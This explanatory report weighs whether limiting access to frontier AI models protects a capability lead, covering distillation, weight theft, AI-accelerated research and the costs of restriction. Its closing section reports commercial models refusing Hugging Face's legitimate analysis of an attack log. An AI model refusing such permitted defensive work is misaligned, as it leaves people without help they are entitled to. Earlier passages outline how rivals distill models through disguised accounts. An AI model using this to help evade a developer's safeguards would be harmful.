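# Whether restricting access can protect a lead in frontier AI, and what a developer's own security has to do with it

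## What a capability lead is and how it can be lost

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and they normally sell access over the internet. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began reserving some of their models' most sensitive abilities for organisations they had picked or checked. They cited safety, since a model that finds security holes in software is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

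People disagree about whether these limits also keep a developer, or its country, ahead of rivals. Supporters think they give the leader valuable months. Critics reply that rivals catch up anyway, while the leader loses customers and goodwill. A more basic doubt is that limits on users may matter little if a rival can break into the developer's network and copy the model.

A capability lead is the time a follower needs to reach what the leader can already do, usually measured in months. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for example, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models in the class of its Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Time is a better measure than test scores, because a gap of ten points on a test may represent a week's work or a year's. The lead begins when the leader has the capability, which may be well before the public hears of it. According to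 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the company announced the model. A rival that matched it six months after the announcement would have been about seven and a half months behind.

For a company, a lead means a product that competitors cannot yet sell, and the revenue helps pay for the next model. A lead may also help a company extend it, because developers increasingly use their own models, including unreleased ones, for AI research. Governments have larger stakes in mind. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, argued that AI as capable as human experts across many fields would reshape the economy and transform the international order. Toner heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. A lead can also help with defence.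 If the leader's model can find flaws in the world's software, people can use the months before others have such a model to repair them.

### What a trained model consists of

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called model weights. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them, using an enormous quantity of text and other data, until the model's outputs are good. Toner estimates that the file for one of today's leading models is probably several terabytes. Anyone with the file and the chips to run it has the model's abilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. They can also alter the model, and can often remove its safeguards.

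Training a model takes three inputs: algorithmic secrets, data and hardware. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished know-how about designing and training models, such as the order of training steps or an idea that nobody outside the developer has tried. Some can be stated in a single sentence. Training data includes text collected from the web, examples written by experts for the purpose, and material generated by other models. Hardware means large numbers of advanced chips. A rival that steals chip designs still needs a factory able to make the chips, and very few exist.

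The model is also distinct from the product around it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses "system" only for a model together with its interface, safety filters and other components around it. A developer can therefore use one set of weights to serve several groups of customers under different rules, and much of controlled access now works this way.

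### Forms of controlled access

The tightest arrangement is internal use, where only the developer's own staff can use the model. Under a looser arrangement, the developer also gives access to selected partners, whom it approaches or approves one by one, often for a single purpose.

Vetted-access programmes make that selection through applications. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the one it began for security work in February 2026. Anthropic's equivalent has had three tiers since October 2026, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work.

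Developers usually sell general access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to the developer's servers and receives the model's output, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models. They could not have done this if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines.

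Even general access has exclusions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred firms more than half owned by companies based in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China, wherever those firms operate. A developer can also limit what paying customers see. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it hid the reasoning the model writes before answering and showed users a summary instead.

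With open weights, the developer publishes the file. Anyone can download it, and the developer cannot take it back.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

The modern practice goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model for fear of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version instead, then released larger versions in May and August and the full weights in November. OpenAI called this a staged release, meant to give people time to study each version before the next came out.

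OpenAI acknowledged at the outset that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit their number and gain time for discussion. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a language model more than five times as large. The blog post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) explains this kind of speed by arguing that the hard part of a new technology is generally showing that a problem can be solved. On that view, OpenAI gave away its most useful information the day it announced GPT-2.

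Withholding GPT-2 would therefore have done little to keep OpenAI ahead, but it was more effective at delaying public release. Several of the groups that could build such models also chose to hold back their largest versions, and in August OpenAI knew of no public release of a model of GPT-2's full size.

OpenAI moved to paid access through an API with GPT-3 in 2020. It said it did so partly for safety, but also because sales would fund its research and few customers could afford to run so large a model themselves. Paid API access remained the normal way to release a frontier model until April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

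Anthropic instead offered the model through a programme set out in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It limited access mainly because the model was skilled at hacking. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and without human guidance it had developed many of the attacks to exploit them. Anthropic wanted defenders to have these abilities before they spread. Its scaling policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction.

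The limits on access were imperfect from the start and did not last long. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few outsiders had gained access on the day of the announcement. In early June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access, and said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Fable 5 is identical to the restricted Mythos 5 except for limits on certain subjects, including security and biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

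Governments can also restrict access. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both new models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the company suspended access for all customers rather than try to sort them by nationality. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### Five routes to the leader's capability

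A follower can do its own research by hiring scientists, buying chips, reading what others publish and training a model. The groups of 2019 matched GPT-2 this way, and anyone with enough money and talent can use the same approach.

A follower can train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and uses the answers as training data, or has the model grade the follower's own attempts. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms, so the follower works through disguised accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that rivals can acquire powerful capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. Toner is more reserved, saying that distillation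 can speed up or replace some phases of a follower's work but cannot reproduce a whole model.

The remaining routes go through the leader's own organisation. A follower can steal the weights, which means getting several terabytes out of a guarded network. It can steal training data or algorithmic secrets, and a secret may be only a sentence long and written in a chat message. It can also hire people who know the secrets, since researchers change employers often and take much of what they have learned with them.

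A lead lasts about as long as the follower's fastest open route to catching up takes, so closing that route extends the lead only until the next fastest one succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower needs ten months to match the leader by research alone, seven if it can also distill the leader's model, and two if it steals the weights. While theft is possible, the lead is two months, and even a perfect ban on distillation would not extend it. If the leader stops theft but not distillation, the lead is seven months. If it stops both, the lead is ten months, and no restriction on customers will extend it much further while the follower's own researchers keep working.

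Theft may fail, so it is more realistic to give it a probability. Suppose it has a 30% chance of succeeding at two months, and the follower distills if it fails. The average lead is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.5 months. Blocking distillation raises the average to 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 months. Access rules extend the lead less when the developer's security is weaker. Here the block adds 2.1 months, compared with three under perfect security.

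A follower can also combine these routes. Distilled data speeds up its own research, a stolen training recipe shows how to use that data, and a newly hired researcher may know which experiments failed. Blocking distillation can therefore slow even a follower that also relies on other routes. A follower cannot distill a model it cannot query, so each month that a developer uses a model only internally delays distillation by a month. This does not delay the follower's own experiments or a thief who is already inside the network.

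| Route | What limits on users can do | What internal security can do |
|---|---|---|
| Own research | Deny the follower the leader's model as a research assistant | Keep unpublished methods from shortening the work |
| Training on the leader's outputs | Slow it directly, by refusing accounts, capping use or hiding the model's working | Little |
| Theft of weights | Little, as long as customers never hold the file | Slow or prevent it |
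| Theft of secrets or data | Little | Slow or prevent it, if suppliers are secure too |
| Hiring people who know | Nothing | Limit how much any one employee learns |

### Preventing misuse and protecting a lead

Developers restrict access for two easily confused purposes: to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would do harm with them, and to keep rivals behind. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists "competitive advantage" among the reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought. Anthropic had both purposes when it banned Chinese-controlled firms in 2025, because it feared military use of its models and distillation by competitors.

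The two purposes require keeping out different people. A criminal who wants help breaking into a hospital's network has to ask for something suspicious, but a rival's engineers can send requests that look like any other customer's. Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt distillers send, a request for careful data analysis. It would look harmless on its own, and is recognizable as distillation only because tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A filter that stops every dangerous request could still let all of these prompts through.

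Project Glasswing fits the purpose of preventing misuse much better than that of protecting a lead. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", but it looked to governments for help with that and did not present the restriction as the means. The launch partners included Google, one of Anthropic's chief competitors, though the terms confined partners to security work. The programme could have led to every serious flaw being repaired in time without delaying any rival's next model. It may still have delayed some, because for nine weeks would-be distillers had no ordinary way to buy the model's answers. Fable 5's restrictions are aimed more directly at rivals. It refuses requests that look like distillation, and it is designed to give worse help to people who are building cutting-edge AI.

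## The case that restricting access preserves a lead

A developer's own staff usually work with a frontier model for months before the public can. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, policy researchers Delaney and Acharya (2025) called these internal models America's greatest technological advantage, but also a serious vulnerability because rivals might steal them. They expected developers to hold back more as AI got better at AI research, asking, "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?"

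Others had already argued that a small lead could grow quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that once AI could do AI research, it might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. On that view, a slight lead at the start of such a year could become a large one by the end. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took the same possibility seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), though they thought rival states would sabotage a project before letting one country gain such a lead.

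These arguments give four reasons to think that withholding a model protects a lead. Rivals cannot train on its outputs or use it in their own research, they may not learn what it has shown to be possible, and meanwhile the leader can use it to build the next model. However, none of these writers relies only on restricting customers' access. Aschenbrenner mainly wanted developers to guard their secrets, and Delaney and Acharya asked for better security and more government oversight of internal models. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) about Chinese developers' unauthorized use of American models, and did not object to releasing models in general.

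### Outputs and tools that rivals cannot buy

When a developer sells answers from its best model, competitors can train on them, whatever its terms of service say. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined how developers with a tenth of the leader's computing power might keep up by out-inventing the leader, copying its innovations or training on its models' outputs. It found the last option the most promising, but noted that leaders could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers. Followers would then have to train on the outputs of older or weaker models.

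This should matter more as the problems get harder, because followers also use a leader's model to grade their own model's attempts. CNAS points out that checking a sum takes little ability, but judging whether a whole codebase has been correctly converted to another programming language takes a very capable model. A follower with only last year's models would struggle to grade this year's hardest tasks. Distillers do seem to want the newest model. When Anthropic released one during a distillation campaign by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

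CNAS also argues that the gains spread and accumulate. Once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's abilities, others can distill that developer's model, so a single well-disguised customer may help many companies. Each round also leaves the follower with a stronger model, which can learn more from the next round. If so, a follower that misses one generation of outputs will learn less from the next one too.

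The size of this effect is hard to establish. A direct test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS relies partly on how companies behave, arguing that those in a cutthroat market would be making a remarkable mistake if they kept distilling for no benefit. This is good evidence that distillation is worth what it costs the follower, but much weaker evidence that it saves the follower many months, because the answers may be cheap enough for a small benefit to justify the expense.

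A rival can also use the model to write code, debug training runs and plan experiments. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, warns that stolen internal models could help Chinese developers build their next generation, either by automating research or by producing training data. A paying customer would get much of the same help without stealing anything. Some developers already reserve such tools for their own staff. Delaney and Acharya mention a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and offers only to its own engineers.

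A follower that buys access also gets to use someone else's chips. The model runs on the provider's servers, so a Chinese developer short of computing power can generate training data there and save its own hardware for other work. CNAS makes this point about distillation, but it applies equally to a follower that uses the model as a research assistant. Export controls on chips are less effective if the same company can buy the output of a model running on a provider's chips.

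### What rivals do not know is possible

As with GPT-2, rivals can benefit from a new model without using it, because they learn what can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile and gives two later examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although public information was limited. Several developers matched OpenAI's o1 approach within months, some with several times less training compute. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, but rivals could still see that a model did better when it reasoned at length before answering.

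To benefit from this, a leader has to keep quiet about its model as well as withhold it, and developers often prefer to announce. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, months before it planned to release the model. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities in detail while declining to sell it generally. In both cases, rivals learned what they could aim for. A developer that stays silent gives up publicity that attracts customers, investors and recruits, and it can't warn of a danger without describing it.

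Developers can guard the way they achieved a result more closely than the result itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR still published its main conclusions, so anyone can read that a large speed-up is attainable, but not how Anthropic attained it.

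Even a rival that understood a new method immediately would have to train a model with it. Epoch AI assumes this takes about three months, during which the leader keeps advancing. Keeping the method secret adds to that delay, because the rival must first work it out by experiment.

### Using the model to build the next one

Withholding a model slows the follower down, and the leader can also use the model to speed up its own research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers advance at the same pace and one is six months ahead. The leader then starts using a private model that makes its research 1.3 times as fast and that the follower lacks. Over a year, the leader does 12 × 1.3 = 15.6 months' worth of research at the old pace and the follower does 12, so the lead grows by 3.6 months, to 9.6. If the leader lets the follower use the same model, both do 15.6 months' worth and the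 lead stays at six months.

The better a model is at AI research, the more of its lead a developer loses by letting rivals use it. Suppose a rival is six months behind at the current pace of research, and the developer shares a model that makes research 1.3 times as fast. The rival can then cover that distance in 6 ÷ 1.3 = 4.6 months. If the model doubled the pace of research, sharing it would cut the lead to three months.

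The figure of 9.6 months is less reliable because it assumes that the follower builds no such tool all year. More plausibly, the follower builds one after six months, when it reaches the point where the leader started. Over the year, it then does six months of research at the old pace and 6 × 1.3 = 7.8 months' worth at the new one, for a total of 13.8. The leader, with its six-month head start, reaches 6 + 15.6 = 21.6. The gap has widened from 6 to 7.8 months of old-pace research, but the follower can now cover that in 7.8 ÷ 1.3 = 6 months, so it is still six months behind.

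In this example, withholding the tool keeps the lead from shrinking but does not lengthen it. The lead grows in calendar time only if the follower also takes longer than the leader did on some step, perhaps because it has fewer chips. The table compares these cases with one in which the follower has a weaker tool of its own from the start.

| Follower's research tool (invented numbers) | Gap after a year, in months of research at the old pace | Months the follower needs to close that gap |
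|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Its own, 1.15 times as fast, all year | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Its own, 1.3 times as fast, from month six | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| The leader's, 1.3 times as fast, all year | 6.0 | 4.6 |

### How much AI speeds up its developer's research

Public benchmarks show that AI models are getting better at research tasks, but Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that they cannot show how much this speeds up AI development. Measuring that effect requires evidence from inside a developer, and most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic.

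In September 2026, Anthropic introduced regular measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the work on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

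"Led" means that AI does most of the task from high-level instructions while a person supervises, which is one step below full autonomy. AI did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

An obvious weakness is that Claude was grading Claude. The percentage also measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work gets done. A developer could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and gain little speed if those tasks were easy or if checking the results took as long as doing the work.

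Anthropic has also tested research judgement, which may be harder to automate than coding. It compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Claude improved quickly, but this test also doesn't measure speed.

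METR's investigation came closer to measuring speed. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the newer pace at 1.9 times the older one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation.

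Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggested that the drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, while much of AI research is less clear-cut.

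In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer fits once internal models are included, so a rival who watches only what Anthropic sells may underestimate how fast the company is progressing.

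A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. A model's capability depends on its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of four (2²) to nine (3²).

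Cotra raises the figure to about ten, because researchers find the easier ideas first and then need more labour to keep the same pace. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve.

A July note from METR (2026) independently supports a large effect, though not a figure that high. It starts from the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the new code is as good and as concise as the old, their total output in a standard economic model rises to √8 (about 2.8) times its former level. The other models METR tried also put output at more than twice the former level.

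Anthropic had earlier been sceptical that such gains would change much. When its staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research questioned both the self-reports and the way Anthropic converted productivity into overall progress, and guessed that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough to double progress. If staff are now right about a twelvefold gain, METR's finding is closer to Redwood's guess than to Anthropic's estimate.

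### Followers have research tools too

One objection is that every serious rival also uses AI in its research. MiniMax, for example, claims that its M2.7 model helped to train itself. A follower can also run open-weight models and buy access to whatever other developers sell. The leader's gain therefore depends on how much better its tool is than the follower's. In the invented example, if the follower's own tool makes it 1.15 times as fast, the leader's gain over the year falls by half, from 3.6 months of research at the old pace to 1.8.

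When a developer withholds a model, a follower loses only the difference between that model and the next best one it can get. If OpenAI sells a model about as good as one Anthropic withholds, a rival loses very little by not having Anthropic's. The argument that restricting access preserves a lead is therefore strongest when one developer is well ahead of everyone else, or when several leaders restrict access at about the same time.

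On Cotra's assumptions, a large difference between tools also produces a smaller difference in results. A tool that made researchers nine times as fast would triple the pace at which algorithms improve, and one that made them four times as fast would double it. The better tool speeds up researchers 2.25 times as much as the other, but its owner improves algorithms only 1.5 times as fast. Over a year, though, the leader would make 36 months of progress at the old pace and the follower 24, so a follower with quite a good tool could still fall well behind.

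Supporters can reply that a research tool's usefulness is limited by how many copies its owner can run. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Few followers could afford that. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the benefits of using more of the best AI for one's own research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected them to become much larger within a few years. Those benefits could then widen the gap in capability even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same.

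This is a good reason to expect leaders to stay ahead, but only partly a reason to restrict access. A company with ten times the chips could run more research agents than its rivals even if everyone used the same model. Withholding the model matters most against a follower that has the staff and chips to use a better research tool but cannot yet build one, or a follower that would run the model on the leader's chips if it could buy access.

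We still don't know how much such a follower loses. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and neither that comparison nor Anthropic's 26% figure measures how much AI is speeding up research at MiniMax or DeepSeek. If their research has also doubled in pace, Anthropic's acceleration has not extended its lead over them.

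## The case that restriction buys little time and costs the leader

Critics of restriction doubt that a follower needs the leader's model at all. They point to advances that rivals reproduced within months, and they argue that any delay harms the leader's revenue, alliances and defence, its access to foreign talent, and public oversight. Their case is stronger on quick reproduction than on most of these harms.

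### Advances that rivals reproduced

Google DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 at a protein-prediction contest in late 2020 and published its methods on July 15, 2021. A small academic team published a similar system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day. The team had known the outline of DeepMind's design, but not its detailed architecture or training methods. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing power to train as AlphaFold 2, and puts its score in the contest at 80%, against 90% for AlphaFold 2.

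Rivals caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning models working about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead over Anthropic would have been longer than two weeks, by an unknown amount.

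DeepMind and OpenAI had both announced their results, so these cases are weaker evidence about a developer that stays silent. There is also a selection problem, because critics can't count a discovery that a company has kept secret for years and no rival has matched.

Epoch AI itself doubts that a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power can make up the difference by copying. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights. These points only partly answer the critics, because an advantage in computing power does not depend on restricting access.

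Security specialists expected Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills to spread in the same way. In a June 2026 WIRED article, *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier said smaller open models could already match its performance with more sophisticated prompting. He expected other models to equal its creativity and tenacity "within months". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous abilities, had said in April that people should prepare for these skills to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months.

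By early July the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool it called equivalent to Mythos, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The announcement alone is poor evidence that the tools are equivalent, because a company can easily make such a claim.

### What two encryption findings imply about a third developer

The newest case concerns encryption, which protects bank payments, private messages and medical records. Most of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time without the key. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief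 technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

The companies have not broken encryption, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei adds that Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that it had made similar, though lesser, progress.

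OpenAI and Anthropic each found a weakness separately, which suggests that neither relied on a private technique the other lacked. Anthropic would have found one even if OpenAI had never built its model, so restricting access to that model would not have prevented Anthropic's discovery. Critics of restriction can fairly argue that the same may be true of many other discoveries.

It is harder to draw conclusions about a third developer with fewer chips and a weaker model. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates, so the discoveries may have come months apart. Anthropic and OpenAI also have more in common than two developers picked at random would. Both have frontier models and vast computing power, both were deliberately testing their models on cryptography, and their researchers read the same papers. Google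 has made less progress, which suggests that even a very rich developer can trail them.

An earlier finding gives more reason to worry about the third developer. In July, Anthropic described two attacks that Mythos Preview devised. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and the other worked against a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The Decoder reported that human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, and that the model found the attack on it in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in that branch of mathematics and mostly managed the project.

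If December's findings were similar, then the scarce ingredient was the model, and a third developer could repeat them soon after it had one as good. The two finds are little evidence of when it will get such a model. But it would already know roughly where to look, since the companies have said that the flaws are in encryption now in use and not in the "post-quantum" standards meant to replace it.

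How useful the delay is depends on how quickly people can act. Suppose a rival is nine months behind and finds the weaknesses in September 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would be safe, because they plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of that year. But ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) notes that American and British authorities are aiming for a general changeover by the start of 2031. Nine months would therefore be far too short for most other organisations.

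*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of dangerous findings, because defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI companies. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had. Officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work, which is a different problem from China making the same discoveries unaided.

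### Revenue that would pay for computing power

A leader that sells less has less to spend on chips. The best-documented loss came from Anthropic's 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled firms. The Decoder reported an estimated cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and an Anthropic executive expected competitors to pick up some of the business. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, put the forgone revenue at "several hundred million dollars" in a statement that NDTV covered in February 2026.

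That is small compared with what Anthropic spends. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases in the company's stock-market filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. Even a loss of $500 million would equal about 0.1% of those leases, or 0.4% of the money on hand.

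Withholding the best model from everyone should cost far more than turning away one group of customers. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their most advanced models, and that businesses need to know they will keep their access. The argument is reasonable, but the article doesn't estimate the loss.

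How much revenue a developer loses by restricting a model depends largely on whether a competitor sells an equivalent. If none does, most customers will keep paying for the developer's older model and upgrade later, so the developer loses little. If one does, customers may switch to it, but followers can buy it too. Restriction therefore tends to lose the developer the most revenue when it does the least to slow followers.

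Policing customers has drawbacks too. Toner warns that measures against distillation will sometimes flag legitimate work and make a product harder to use. The measures can also take staff away from work on other threats, such as Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks.

### Foreign researchers

Restrictions can also shut out people who build the models. The June export-control order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such rules could also reach customers' staff. The law may treat a foreign employee's use of a controlled model as an export, even when the employee only uses internal software that sends requests to the model.

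The United States has a lot of research talent to lose by restricting access. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living. The better the models get at research, the more an employee loses by being barred from the best one. If Anthropic's staff are roughly right that AI has made them twelve times as fast, limiting a researcher to a much weaker model would waste a lot of talent.

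Still, the June order lasted less than three weeks, and the idea that such orders will drive researchers away is a prediction. Toner accepts that developers need to vet and monitor people who handle sensitive secrets, and says that state employment laws may discourage them from doing so. Toner opposes "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures" where "a scalpel" would do.

### Allies who look elsewhere

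Customers abroad learned in June that they could lose an American model overnight. Louise Marie Hurel, who wrote RUSI's critique of the order, expects this to push allies towards open-weight and home-grown models. Hurel cites the European Commission's plans for AI tools developed in Europe, and a British industry group that includes the arms maker BAE Systems and wants to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

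Restriction did not cause all of this. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, another of Hurel's examples, in February 2026, two months before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Open-weight models also appeal to users for other reasons, including their low price, and American companies use Chinese ones too. In July, more than 50 companies signed an open letter calling open-weight models essential to American leadership in AI. Several of them were already using Chinese models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

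Losing allies also may not shorten the lead. A free download earns its developer nothing directly, so a new user brings DeepSeek much less money for chips than a paying user would bring OpenAI. Hurel worries more about Chinese soft power and mistrust between allies. Both are serious problems for a country, but they could grow for years without bringing any follower closer to the frontier.

### Defenders left without the tool

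Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, investigated a break-in in July and tried to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

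David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, concluded from the episode that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also cited 15 critical bugs that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed after American models refused, but that figure comes from a single developer.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures. The trouble came from safeguards that assessed the text but not who had sent it. A vetted-access programme might have solved this if Hugging Face had joined before the attack. Hugging Face advised having a capable model ready on one's own machines.

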